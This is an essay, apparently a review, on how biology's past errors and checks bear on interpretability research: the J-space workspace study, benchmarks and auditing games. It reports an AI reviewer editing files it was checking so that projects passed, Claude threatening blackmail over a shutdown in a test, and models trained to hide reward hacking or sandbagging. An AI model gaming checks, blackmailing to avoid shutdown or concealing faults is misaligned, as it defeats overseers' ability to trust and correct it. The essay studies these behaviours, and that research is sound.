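Readers of a paper usually cannot see choices that appear only in its code. This matters more as AI agents begin to write research reports. For *The Story is Not the Science* (February 2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues built an AI system that reads a report, runs its code and tries to reproduce its results. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. Half of the AI agents' projects replicated known work, and the other half addressed open questions.

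One AI agent studied the indirect-object task and concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's. The agent may have remembered the published result and written the conclusion it expected. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had tested its circuit on only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72, so the undisclosed choice made the result look slightly worse, but a reader of the report could not have known that.

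More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of whether their claims, plans and evidence were consistent. These figures may make the projects look worse than they are, because the checks covered minor faults such as repeated code, and a project failed a check if the system marked it as failing in any of three runs. Counting a failure in any run is another case of many tests without a correction. If the system wrongly fails a sound project 10% of the time, three independent runs raise the chance of a wrong failure to about 27% (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27).

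Human reviewers used the same checklists and found 87 problems. The AI system found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers had missed. When Bai and colleagues prevented it from running code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%. But the reviewers were three of the researchers, and each project had only one reviewer. In early runs, the AI system also sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check so that a project would pass, although it had been instructed not to.

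## Early claims that held up, and where the comparison with biology fails

Most of the biologists described so far turned out to be wrong, so their cases cannot show whether correct claims looked any different at the time. Three claims that held up make a better test: nerve cells are separate, cells contain a Golgi apparatus, and genes are made of DNA. Other scientists seriously doubted each claim at first, sometimes with good reason.

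### One stain, two conclusions

In 1873 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi found a way to stain nerve tissue with potassium dichromate and silver nitrate. The stain colours only a few cells in every hundred, but it blackens them almost completely, including their fine branches. Golgi followed the branches and concluded that nerve fibres merge into one continuous network. Cajal began using the same stain in 1887 and concluded a year later that nerve cells are separate and their fibres end freely. They shared a Nobel Prize in 1906, and Golgi used his lecture to attack Cajal's theory.

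Neither Golgi nor Cajal could see the gap where two nerve cells meet. It is typically about 20 nanometres wide, and a light microscope cannot separate points closer than about 200 nanometres, so fibres that touched would have looked the same as fibres that had fused. If Cajal had relied only on what he could see there, his confidence would have been premature.

Cajal chose his specimens well. He used embryos and young animals, whose nerve fibres are mostly bare and less crowded, so he could often follow one to its end. In adult tissue, fatty sheaths around many fibres keep the stain out, and the branches form a tangle in which crossing fibres seem to join.

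Other scientists had evidence that did not depend on the stain. Wilhelm His saw nerve fibres growing out of single cells in embryos, although the fibres might have fused later. Auguste Forel found that when a nerve cell degenerates after an injury, the damage usually stops at the edge of that cell, which would be hard to explain if nerve cells formed one continuous network.

In the 1950s electron microscopists finally saw the gap between nerve cells, with a separate membrane on each side. In 1959 Edwin Furshpan and David Potter described an exception in crayfish, a junction where electric current passes directly from one nerve cell to the next. Biologists later found that tiny channels, called gap junctions, connect such cells, but each cell still has its own membrane. In 2023 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues reported that part of the nerve net in young comb jellies consists of fused cells,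 so something like Golgi's network does exist in at least one animal.

### The organelle that looked like an artefact

In 1898 Golgi used a variant of his stain on the nerve cells of a barn owl and saw a dark net inside them. Other microscopists found similar structures in many kinds of cell, but their shape changed with the method, and they were hard to see in living cells. Many concluded that the stain had created the net. As late as 1949, George Palade and Albert Claude argued that it was an artefact of how microscopists treated fatty material in the cell.

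In 1954 Albert Dalton and Marie Felix published electron micrographs that showed the Golgi apparatus as a stack of flattened sacs. They had fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide, the compound that produced mesosomes in bacteria, so the pictures alone could not rule out that the stacks were also an artifact. Biochemists provided better evidence by separating the sacs from broken cells and finding characteristic enzymes in them. In the 1960s Palade, who had changed his mind, and James Jamieson gave slices of living pancreas radioactive amino acids and tracked the new proteins through the Golgi apparatus on their way out of the cell. Because the apparatus was already processing proteins in living cells, staining could not have created it.

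The believers were right, but for about fifty years their evidence was little better than the evidence for mesosomes in 1960. Any sceptics who said the structure did not exist were also too confident, because a real organelle that stains badly would have given equally unreliable results.

### Avery and the trace of protein

In 1928 the bacteriologist Frederick Griffith found that harmless pneumonia bacteria could become deadly when he mixed them with dead bacteria of a deadly strain, and that the changed bacteria had deadly descendants. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty purified the substance that caused the change and identified it as DNA. Its chemical composition matched that of DNA, and it lost its activity when treated with preparations that break down DNA, but not with enzymes that digest protein or RNA.

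Alfred Mirsky, who worked at the same institute, objected that a trace of protein in the DNA might be causing the effect. Chemical tests at the time could miss contamination of about 1%. At that level, one microgram of DNA would contain 10 nanograms of protein, or about 120 billion molecules of ordinary size. Many biologists also thought DNA was too repetitive to carry hereditary information, which made protein seem a more likely explanation.

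The objection led to useful tests. McCarty purified the enzyme that destroys DNA, which made it less likely that a contaminant in the enzyme had stopped the transformation. Rollin Hotchkiss purified DNA until it contained at most about 0.02% protein, and it still transformed bacteria. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase persuaded many of the remaining doubters with an experiment on viruses, although they separated DNA from protein less cleanly than Avery's group had. Historians disagree about how long the doubts delayed acceptance, but the biochemist Erwin Chargaff reorganised his laboratory around DNA soon after he read the 1944 paper.

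### Whether anyone could have told

The scientists' tone would have been a poor guide to whether their claims would hold up. Avery wrote cautiously and Cajal was combative, and both were right. Reputation would have been a worse guide, since Golgi, who was wrong, was far better known than Cajal in 1888.

A better sign that an early claim will hold up is evidence from several methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Cajal's theory had support from stained tissue, embryos and degenerating cells, and Avery's group combined chemical analysis with enzymes. But the Golgi apparatus lacked such evidence until the 1950s, so anyone who strictly required it would have suspended judgment about a real organelle for half a century. That delay may be acceptable, because people can use this standard to judge how much confidence the evidence supports, but not to predict which poorly supported claims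 will turn out to be true.

Famous cases are also a biased sample in which to look for such signs. Historians remember mesosomes and the rete mirabile because they make good stories, while thousands of correct descriptions of bones, nerves and glands became ordinary textbook facts. Most minor mistakes have been forgotten too. A list of famous failures therefore cannot be used to estimate how often early biologists were wrong.

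It can also make a warning sign look more serious than it is. Suppose biologists made 1,000 claims, of which 100 failed, and many of the claims relied on a single method:

| | Failed | Held up | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on one method | 80 | 450 | 15% |
| Used several methods | 20 | 450 | 4% |

Relying on one method is a useful warning sign because claims that did so failed much more often than others. Even so, 85% of those claims held up. A historian who studied only the failures would find that 80% of them relied on one method, and might conclude that such claims are usually wrong. To learn how often claims of either kind failed, the historian would also have to count the successes.

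To find a real failure rate, someone would have to choose a set of claims without knowing how they turned out, such as every claim in one year's issues of a journal, and then follow them up. Counting the failures would still be difficult, because some claims are partly right, like Schwann's theory, which was two-thirds right. Border and colleagues came closer than most by testing 18 candidate genes for depression at once, but they chose the genes that researchers had studied most.

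### What interpretability researchers can do that biologists cannot

Chris Olah, who led the work on *Zoom In*, set out the differences between the two fields in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A neuroscientist can record from only some of the cells in a brain and has time to show an animal only a limited number of pictures. Olah could record every artificial neuron in a network while it processed millions of images, without noise in the recordings or fatigue in the neurons. Researchers can also read the weight of every connection in a network, whereas neuroscientists are still mapping which brain cells connect to which, and even a complete map would not give the strength of each connection.

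Interpretability researchers can also switch off any unit in a network, set it to an exact value or rewrite a single connection. They can all study the same specimen, too. Neuroscientists can't keep returning to the same brain cell indefinitely, because cells change, electrodes have to come out and animals die, but anyone can download an identical copy of InceptionV1 and look at the unit that Olah's group called a car detector.

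Vision models are also easier to study than brains because they reuse the same weights across the whole image, so a researcher who understands one detector understands all its copies. Olah counted about 1,000 distinct neurons in InceptionV1's early vision, few enough that he could realistically study them all, compared with about 150 million cells in the first visual area of the human brain. This advantage has shrunk as networks have grown, since a large language model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token.

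These large advantages remove several of the problems that misled biologists, such as having to kill and stain tissue to look inside it. But better data do not correct a bad inference, as Jonas and Kording showed with a microprocessor they could record perfectly.

In his note, for example, Olah argued that feature visualisation can separate cause from coincidence, since everything in the resulting image is there because it made the neuron fire more. If the image shows a whole dog's head, he wrote, the neuron must be detecting a whole dog's head. He added a caveat about the restrictions that researchers place on the search for the image. But Cammarata's team later concluded that some of the neurons whose images show dogs respond to any symmetrical object facing the camera.

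Some of these advantages can make errors harder to notice. A network that gives the same result every time will reproduce an artefact as reliably as a real finding, much as osmium did. When researchers all study the same copy of InceptionV1, their findings reflect its peculiarities, such as its unusually messy late layers. Researchers who can easily run millions of tests will also find more patterns by chance.

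### What biologists had that interpretability researchers lack

Biologists took about twenty years to reject the mesosome and more than fifty to accept the Golgi apparatus, and the cells they studied stayed much the same throughout. AI companies replace their models within months, so a finding about one model may be out of date before anyone has checked it properly. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which is mostly about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, whom they had invited to comment on it, wrote his first draft with the help of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8.

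Checking is also much faster, which partly makes up for this. The main tool in the Anthropic study is easy to rebuild, and Neel Nanda and two researchers he was mentoring had tried it on another company's model before the study came out. But researchers have to repeat the check for each new model, because separately trained networks have no common ancestor to guarantee that they share parts.

Interpretability researchers also have stronger reasons to announce results early. People deciding whether to release a model need answers before the release. Companies also benefit from attention. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, that hints of consciousness in AI models attract talented staff and encourage customers to form attachments to the product. Such motives don't make a finding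 false, and biologists had ambitions and employers too, but they do make independent checks more important.

### A workspace in a language model

Interpretability and neuroscience resemble each other, so researchers borrow words as well as methods. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes interpretability's link to neuroscience as explicit, and reports that neuroscientists have responded eagerly with their own tools and ideas. A borrowed word can suggest good experiments, but it can also bring in untested claims, as "unit character" did in genetics.

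Gurnee and colleagues borrowed their idea from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness. According to this theory, many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel and mostly out of awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all the other systems can read. People can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

The team started from the first of these abilities and looked for directions in a model's activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They calculated how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at every later one. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, so that a direction would count only if it tended to promote the word in general. The result is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which gives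 one direction for each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. The team uses the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

Researchers can use the lens to both read and change a model's activations. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the current activation is (4, 1, 2). Swapping the two concepts gives (1, 4, 2), and the third number stays the same because it belongs to neither. When the team swapped the two concepts while Claude was working out how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

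A comparison within the J-space study gives stronger evidence that these directions are special. The team split the model's whole representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They tried to change which sport, country or animal the model said it had thought of. Swapping the J-space part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

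The swaps also affected some tasks and not others. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude processed a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. When they removed the most active J-space contents, Claude could still write fluently and classify the sentiment of a text, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

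### What the invited experts said

Anthropic published the responses of several outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and his fellow neuroscientist Lionel Naccache called the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They had an obvious reason to welcome it, having helped to develop the modern version of global workspace theory, but they also listed differences from the brain. Signals in the brain's workspace circulate in loops, whereas a language model passes them through its layers once for each token. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. They added that the study had not fully shown ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing way in which information enters the brain's workspace.

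Dehaene and Naccache also suggested experiments, and the team ran some of them. In one, Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country it implied or a different one. When the team removed the "France" direction from the earlier workspace layers, Claude could still name France when asked, but when asked for a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often as before. Claude seems to need the direction to identify which country to avoid. If the direction only pushed the model towards saying "France", removing it should have made avoidance easier.

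Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study possible consciousness in AI systems separated three claims that the word "workspace" can cover:

- Some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others are not.
- These representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
- The stream also works as the theory describes, connecting specialised modules and broadcasting the same information to all of them.

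Butlin and colleagues thought the evidence was strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. They did not think the study had established the third, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves say they have not found clearly separate modules. Butlin's group also pointed out a selection effect. Gurnee and colleagues report that many parts of the network read from J-space directions, and they treat this as a sign of broadcasting. But the J-lens selects directions with large effects on later output, so it would tend to find well-connected ones even if they had little else in common.

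Nanda was convinced that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, and considered the comparison with the brain the least interesting part of the study. He and two other researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They reproduced the results across languages and found a weaker version of the effect on what the model reports. They could not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, perhaps because the model was less capable or because they had made mistakes.

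Their results on two-step questions had another possible explanation. Suppose someone asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. Swapping "France" for another country might change the answer because the model first works out the country, or only because the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked better than swapping the capital, which supports the first explanation. But in Qwen, swapping the capital always worked better, so Nanda could not rule out the second. He suspected his questions were too easy.

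A separate replication, *Models are blind outside the J-space*, found that J-lens directions accounted for 6.1% of concept representations in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. This is close to Anthropic's figure, but the replication allowed 200 directions and Anthropic allowed 16, so the results agree less closely than the percentages suggest.

### Whether the word adds anything

Hoel objects that the study's main result is built into its method. Gurnee and colleagues defined the J-space by what a model is disposed to say, then found that the model can say what is in it. They accept that some link between the lens and the model's reports follows from the definition. But the definition does not guarantee that a "French" direction will lead the model to Victor Hugo, or that removing "France" will make France harder to avoid. Hoel responds to such results by arguing that anything a system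 can report will naturally be available for reasoning too. That may be true of people, but nobody could assume it of a language model without testing it.

Hoel's criticism of the workspace's boundaries is harder to answer. In the last few layers, the J-lens mostly shows the word the model is about to output. The team calls these "motor" layers and excludes them from the workspace, but concedes that it drew this line partly after seeing the results. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team also shows that the J-lens directions are arranged in similar ways within three blocks of layers, which it interprets as input, workspace and output. It adds that the blocks are less distinct in some models, and that measuring only some of the layers makes them look sharper. Hoel cites an analysis of open models in which the three blocks do not appear, though he warns that it is not an exact replication. Nanda and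 the two researchers found less clean blocks in Qwen, where the middle one seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands.

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), suggests that a mental workspace is a general solution that intelligent systems arrive at. That claim is too broad for the evidence, which comes from one disputed theory of the human brain and a few models made by one company.

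The choice of words matters most when people use the tool to judge whether a model is safe. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail, and the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as it read. When the team suppressed the directions for these words and related ones, Claude sometimes did threaten blackmail. Anthropic suggests that Claude's good behaviour may have depended partly on knowing that the situation was a test. Nanda finds the words informative but is less sure about the suppression result. Suppressing "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write that word, and a model that has not written that a scenario is fictional may then behave differently. Someone who thinks of the J-space as the place where Claude has its thoughts could easily miss this second explanation.

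An AI researcher who commented on Hoel's essay argued that the theory adds no predictions, because any network that reasons in several steps has to store intermediate results, and storing them in a form that many parts can use is efficient. On this view, the study would lose nothing if it called the J-space a set of shared variables. The experiment on avoiding "France" counts somewhat against this, because it came from research on consciousness and gave a result that few people would have thought to look for. But shared variables could also explain that result.

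Hoel, Dehaene and Naccache agree that ignition, an abrupt and all-or-nothing change in activity, would be a better test, since a set of shared variables could also fill up gradually. In analyses the team added later, the early layers represented both meanings of an ambiguous prompt, and the J-space then switched quickly to one of them. Hoel points out that a model has to settle on some interpretation before it answers, so a switch is not surprising. Dehaene and Naccache had proposed a more demanding test, in which researchers would show a model the same image at many levels of contrast. If the theory applies, activity in the early layers should rise steadily with the contrast, while the J-space stays almost empty up to some threshold and then fills abruptly. At the threshold, the same image should sometimes enter the J-space fully and sometimes not at all.

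## Checks that exposed the errors, and their use in interpretability

Dehaene and Naccache predicted the result of their contrast experiment before anyone had run it, so the result could count against their theory. Biologists corrected earlier errors with this and several other checks, each of which would have missed some errors that another would catch. Nobody has counted how often interpretability researchers use equivalent checks, so the last column of this table is a rough judgement based on published work.

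| Check | Error it caught | Error it would have missed | Interpretability counterpart | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent preparation | Mesosomes, which a fixative had created | A fault that both preparations share | Ablating a component in several ways, or combining methods that fail differently | Fairly common, but the methods often share a weakness |
| Randomised control | Depression genes that did no better than other genes | A wrong explanation of a real pattern | Random networks, SAEs with random parts, random sets of components | Growing but optional |
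| Independent specimens | The human rete mirabile, inferred from oxen | A misreading repeated in every specimen | Other models, training runs and kinds of prompt | Uneven; many studies use one model |
| Rescue | Defects caused by a knockdown's side effects | The error about *pak4*, where rescue worked anyway | Restoring a removed component, with random ones for comparison | Restoring is common, the comparison is rare |
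| Strict threshold and replication | Apparent brain activity in a dead salmon | A fault that runs through the whole dataset | Correcting for the number of components tested, then using new prompts | New prompts are common, corrections are rare |
| Prediction before looking | Castle's belief that selection had changed the hooded factor | A wrong theory whose rival predicts the same result | Stating an intervention's effect in advance, or registering a plan | Predictions are common, registered plans are rare |

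If two checks each catch 70% of errors and their misses are independent, 9% of errors get past both (0.3 × 0.3), compared with 30% if both miss the same errors.

Statistical testing is a weak point in interpretability. When Bai and colleagues had their AI system check 30 projects for statistical testing, six of the ten projects by people passed, but none of the 20 by AI agents did. According to the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers still use incompatible measures and often report carefully selected examples.

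### How the checks became normal in biology

Biologists usually adopted such checks widely only after journals, funders or large collaborations had begun to require them. This could take decades.

The slowest correction involved cell lines that laboratories shared. In 1966 the geneticist Stanley Gartler reported that 18 supposedly separate human cell lines were all HeLa, a fast-growing line from one cancer patient, Henrietta Lacks. HeLa cells had contaminated the other cultures and outgrown the original cells. Many cell biologists rejected the finding, which cast doubt on years of their own work, and Walter Nelson-Rees made enemies in the 1970s by publishing lists of contaminated lines. Cell banks eventually agreed on a standard DNA test, and in 2016 the US National Institutes of Health began asking grant applicants how they would confirm the identity of their cells. Sharing materials lets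 laboratories check each other's results, but it also spreads any fault in the materials.

Geneticists changed their methods faster when they had no other way to get results. They founded the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium in 2007 to pool data. Its 2013 study of depression, with about 18,800 people, found no variant that passed the genome-wide threshold. Its 2018 study, with more than 135,000 patients, found 44 places in the genome linked to depression. Meanwhile, researchers who had built careers on candidate genes, including Caspi, kept defending them. In 2012, the journal *Behavior Genetics* announced stricter conditions for publishing candidate-gene studies, nine years after the original claim about the serotonin transporter.

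A journal's reporting rule does little if nobody enforces it. In 2001 Alvis Brazma and colleagues proposed MIAME, a list of what researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. The *Nature* journals required this information from the end of 2002. In 2009 John Ioannidis and colleagues tried to repeat the analyses in 18 microarray papers from *Nature Genetics*. They reproduced two fully and six partly, and failed with the other ten, mainly because the data were missing or incomplete.

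Neuroscientists have also organised contests between theories. From 2018, supporters of global workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory, worked with neutral researchers to agree on experiments and on what each theory predicted. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how strongly a system's parts form a single whole. The team tested 256 people and published the results in 2025. It did not find the lasting synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, and mostly did not find the burst of activity that global workspace theory predicted when an image disappears. Neither side gave up its theory, but because both had committed to their predictions in advance, other scientists could see which ones had failed.

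### Networks with a known mechanism

Interpretability researchers can build a network whose workings they know in advance and test their tools on it, which biologists could not do with animals. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns short human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. A researcher can then check whether a tool recovers the code's steps from the weights.

Compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and none of its features are in superposition. To get more realistic networks, they trained ordinary transformers to follow a chosen circuit. Suppose the circuit triples a number and then adds 2. An input of 1 gives 3 and then 5, and an input of 4 gives 12 and then 14. During training, the researchers copy the intermediate value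 from the run on 4 into the run on 1. A network that follows the circuit should now output 14, and the training penalises any other answer.

This method doesn't disturb the parts of the network outside the circuit during training, so those parts could also affect the output. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped the values in those parts and penalised the network if its answer changed. They produced 86 networks, 85 with circuits from compiled programs and one with a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

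They then used 16 of the networks to compare five automatic circuit-finding methods. The results clearly favoured ACDC over a version of subnetwork probing, whereas earlier comparisons on networks with no agreed answer had been inconclusive. Networks like these can also expose faults in a score. Geng and colleagues found that a circuit sometimes got a better faithfulness score than the known circuit despite reproducing the network's behaviour less well. But each network does only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition, which makes it a poor test for SAEs.

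Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, combined one network of this kind with four ordinary language models. They gave every method the same prompts and kept some of the test data private so that researchers could not tune their methods to it. They define the faithfulness of a circuit as

(circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated).

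If the right answer outscores the wrong one by 4 in the full model, by 3 in the circuit, and by −1 in a model with everything ablated, the faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and reports its average distance from 1. A method therefore can't score well by doing well at only one size. A perfect score is 0. Random circuits scored about 0.7, and the best methods scored below 0.1 on most tasks.

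Mueller and colleagues could test whether a method ranked the true connections above the false ones on the network with a known circuit. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing should score 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Exact activation patching, which measures the effect of each connection separately, scored only 0.28, although it had been the best method for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. So good faithfulness on an ordinary model doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right connections. But this comparison uses only one small network, where random rankings scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, and the team ran exact activation patching on fewer examples because it is slow.

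The benchmark also tests whether researchers can find a particular concept in a model's activations. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If someone has found the activations that represent the carried 1, copying them from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. On school science questions, a method trained to find the answer in Gemma-2-2B passed this kind of test 88% of the time, averaged over layers. Selected single dimensions of the activations passed 82% of the time, and selected SAE features 70%. When the concept was the carried 1, all three methods passed only about a third of the time in the same model.

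Mueller and colleagues summarise this by saying that SAE features are no better than neurons, but their result does not support Cammarata's claim about readable neurons. They use "neuron" for any single number in a list of activations, including those in the residual stream, whereas Cammarata means the units inside a layer. The comparison also tested concepts the researchers had already chosen, but many people use SAEs to look for concepts they had not thought of.

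*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in which other researchers used the benchmark. Entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects. They also located concepts better by using more flexible, non-linear methods. Part of that improvement may come from the flexibility itself, because a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any concept in almost any network. Running the same method on a random network would show how much of the improvement comes from flexibility.

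### Hunting for a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a fault and another team, not told what it is, tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four auditing teams discovered this. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The result shows that fuller access helped, but not how much of the help came from interpretability rather than from the training data.

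Investigators find a fault more easily when they know there is one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game by the UK AI Security Institute that included harmless decoys. The investigators classified one model in five correctly, and later two in five.

A team of people can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

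| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus another model that writes varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that the team had trained more thoroughly not to reveal their secret, the tools made the agent perform slightly worse. Steering towards honesty hurt performance because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

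SAEs did help in some cases. In one group of models, the agent detected a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs using conversation alone and in eight with SAEs, which showed features for AI governance. But two of the prompting tools reached 15. In another case, the SAEs picked out features about programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent followed up with general questions about puzzles. It had the right clue and did not know how to use it, so a low score can reflect a weak investigator as well as a weak tool. The rule of ten guesses can inflate scores, since an agent that listed ten common faults without examining the model would sometimes be right.

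### Whether planted behaviours resemble learned ones

Researchers often call models with planted behaviours "model organisms". As with studies of oxen and fruit flies, the results may not carry over, so a tool that works on these models may not work on the ones people care about. Planted behaviours come from brief training on one narrow subject, while natural faults develop gradually along with everything else the model learns. This difference can make planted behaviours easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that comparing activations before and after the narrow training was often enough to reveal its subject, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

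Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method used to plant a quirk in a model affects how often an activation oracle reveals it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

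The oracle succeeded about 41% of the time on average. It succeeded about 11% of the time when the team had blended the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, and about 16% when the model had learned the quirk by imitating another quirky model's answers. Repeating the training with the data in a different order changed little, so luck does not explain these gaps. The best planting method often differed between tools and between quirks. A score from one set of planted models therefore depends partly on the planting method.

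Most of the successes also depended on comparing the model with a copy from before it acquired the quirk, which auditors of a finished commercial model may not have. The models had only about a billion parameters and quirks such as a preference for pasta, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models or to deception.

Planted behaviours can make tools look too good, but narrow training can also damage a model in ways that make them look worse, so researchers can't correct the scores just by discounting them. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviewed 11 earlier projects. All had checked whether the planted behaviour was present, but none had fully measured whether the model could still hold a normal conversation. In one published set, the models' written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original model's.

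In another set of models, the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76 across 19 models). Part of the remedy is to average the trained weights with the original ones, which slightly weakens the planted behaviour but restores much of the model's normal ability.

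Sheshadri and colleagues accept that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise describes it as unclear whether a tool that helps on planted behaviours helps on natural ones. Failure on an easy planted behaviour is therefore more informative than success, because a tool that misses it probably has a real weakness, while one that finds it has passed only a minimum test. The same applies to circuits, because Gupta and colleagues' training silences everything outside the circuit, whereas GPT-2 small has backup heads that can take over.

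### Proposals for standards

In 2020 Leavitt and Morcos argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and too rarely stated hypotheses that an experiment could disprove. They gave an example of how intuition fails in spaces with many dimensions. If 10,000 numbers each vary independently around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the point they define almost always lies in a thin shell about 100 (√10,000) from the centre. People expect it to lie near the middle, because they picture a bell curve with most of its contents there.

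This matters for feature visualisation, which searches for an artificial neuron's ideal image. If the neuron responds to random static, the search may produce a plain grey square, the average of all static, although the neuron hardly responds to grey squares. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to quantify such claims, check that a method reflects the network and test whether an explanation helps people predict what the network will do. In one study they cite, saliency maps did not help people make these predictions. Random controls have become more common since then, but researchers still present selective examples, which Leavitt and Morcos had complained about.

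Hu and colleagues proposed five principles in November 2026, along with a general warning that every result depends on how researchers measured it. For the claim that one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B stores what the model knows about Barack Obama, the warning means that researchers should first repeat Yona and colleagues' experiment with the same activation strength for every name.

1. *Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis.* The neuron might be the most visible member of a group. Researchers could ablate it and check whether the model still recalls the facts.
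2. *Separate information that is present from information that is used.* Researchers can read an object's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people sort objects. The Obama neuron does well here, because activating it changes the model's answers.
3. *Separate having an effect from having a particular role.* The neuron might hold the facts or only act as a label that other parts use to look them up. If it is a label, ablating some later components should remove one fact, such as Obama's birthplace, while the neuron still fires and the other facts survive.
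4. *Work out how the parts depend on each other.* Researchers would need to find what makes the neuron fire and which components respond to it, then disturb one and measure the others.
5. *Look for what stays the same elsewhere.* The six other models that gave weaker evidence for such neurons may still have a compact signal for each person, spread over several neurons.

The principles help researchers find what a claim like this one still lacks, but they do not specify how much evidence is enough. Nobody has yet shown that researchers who follow them make fewer mistakes.

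Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want other researchers to keep checking claims after they are published. Their main example is a pair of peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of how small networks learn a mathematical operation. A third paper showed that both explanations were partly right and that the methods used in the two papers had made their results hard to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, failed experiments and criticism, which are now scattered across forums and chat servers. Researchers would use what they learn there to develop guidelines, and an auditing system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

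Lan and colleagues cite MIAME as a precedent, and its history suggests what could go wrong. Authors formally complied with MIAME, but other scientists still could not repeat their analyses. Lan and colleagues warn against treating guidelines as a checklist and admit that the platform would need many active users, but they do not explain why a busy researcher would spend time checking someone else's circuit. In biology, journals and funders could give researchers a reason by refusing papers or money. They have less power over interpretability, where companies publish much of the best-known work on their own websites.

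### Judging an interpretation by its use

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team argues that researchers should measure progress on a proxy task, an objective task they can do today that stands in for something they will need later.

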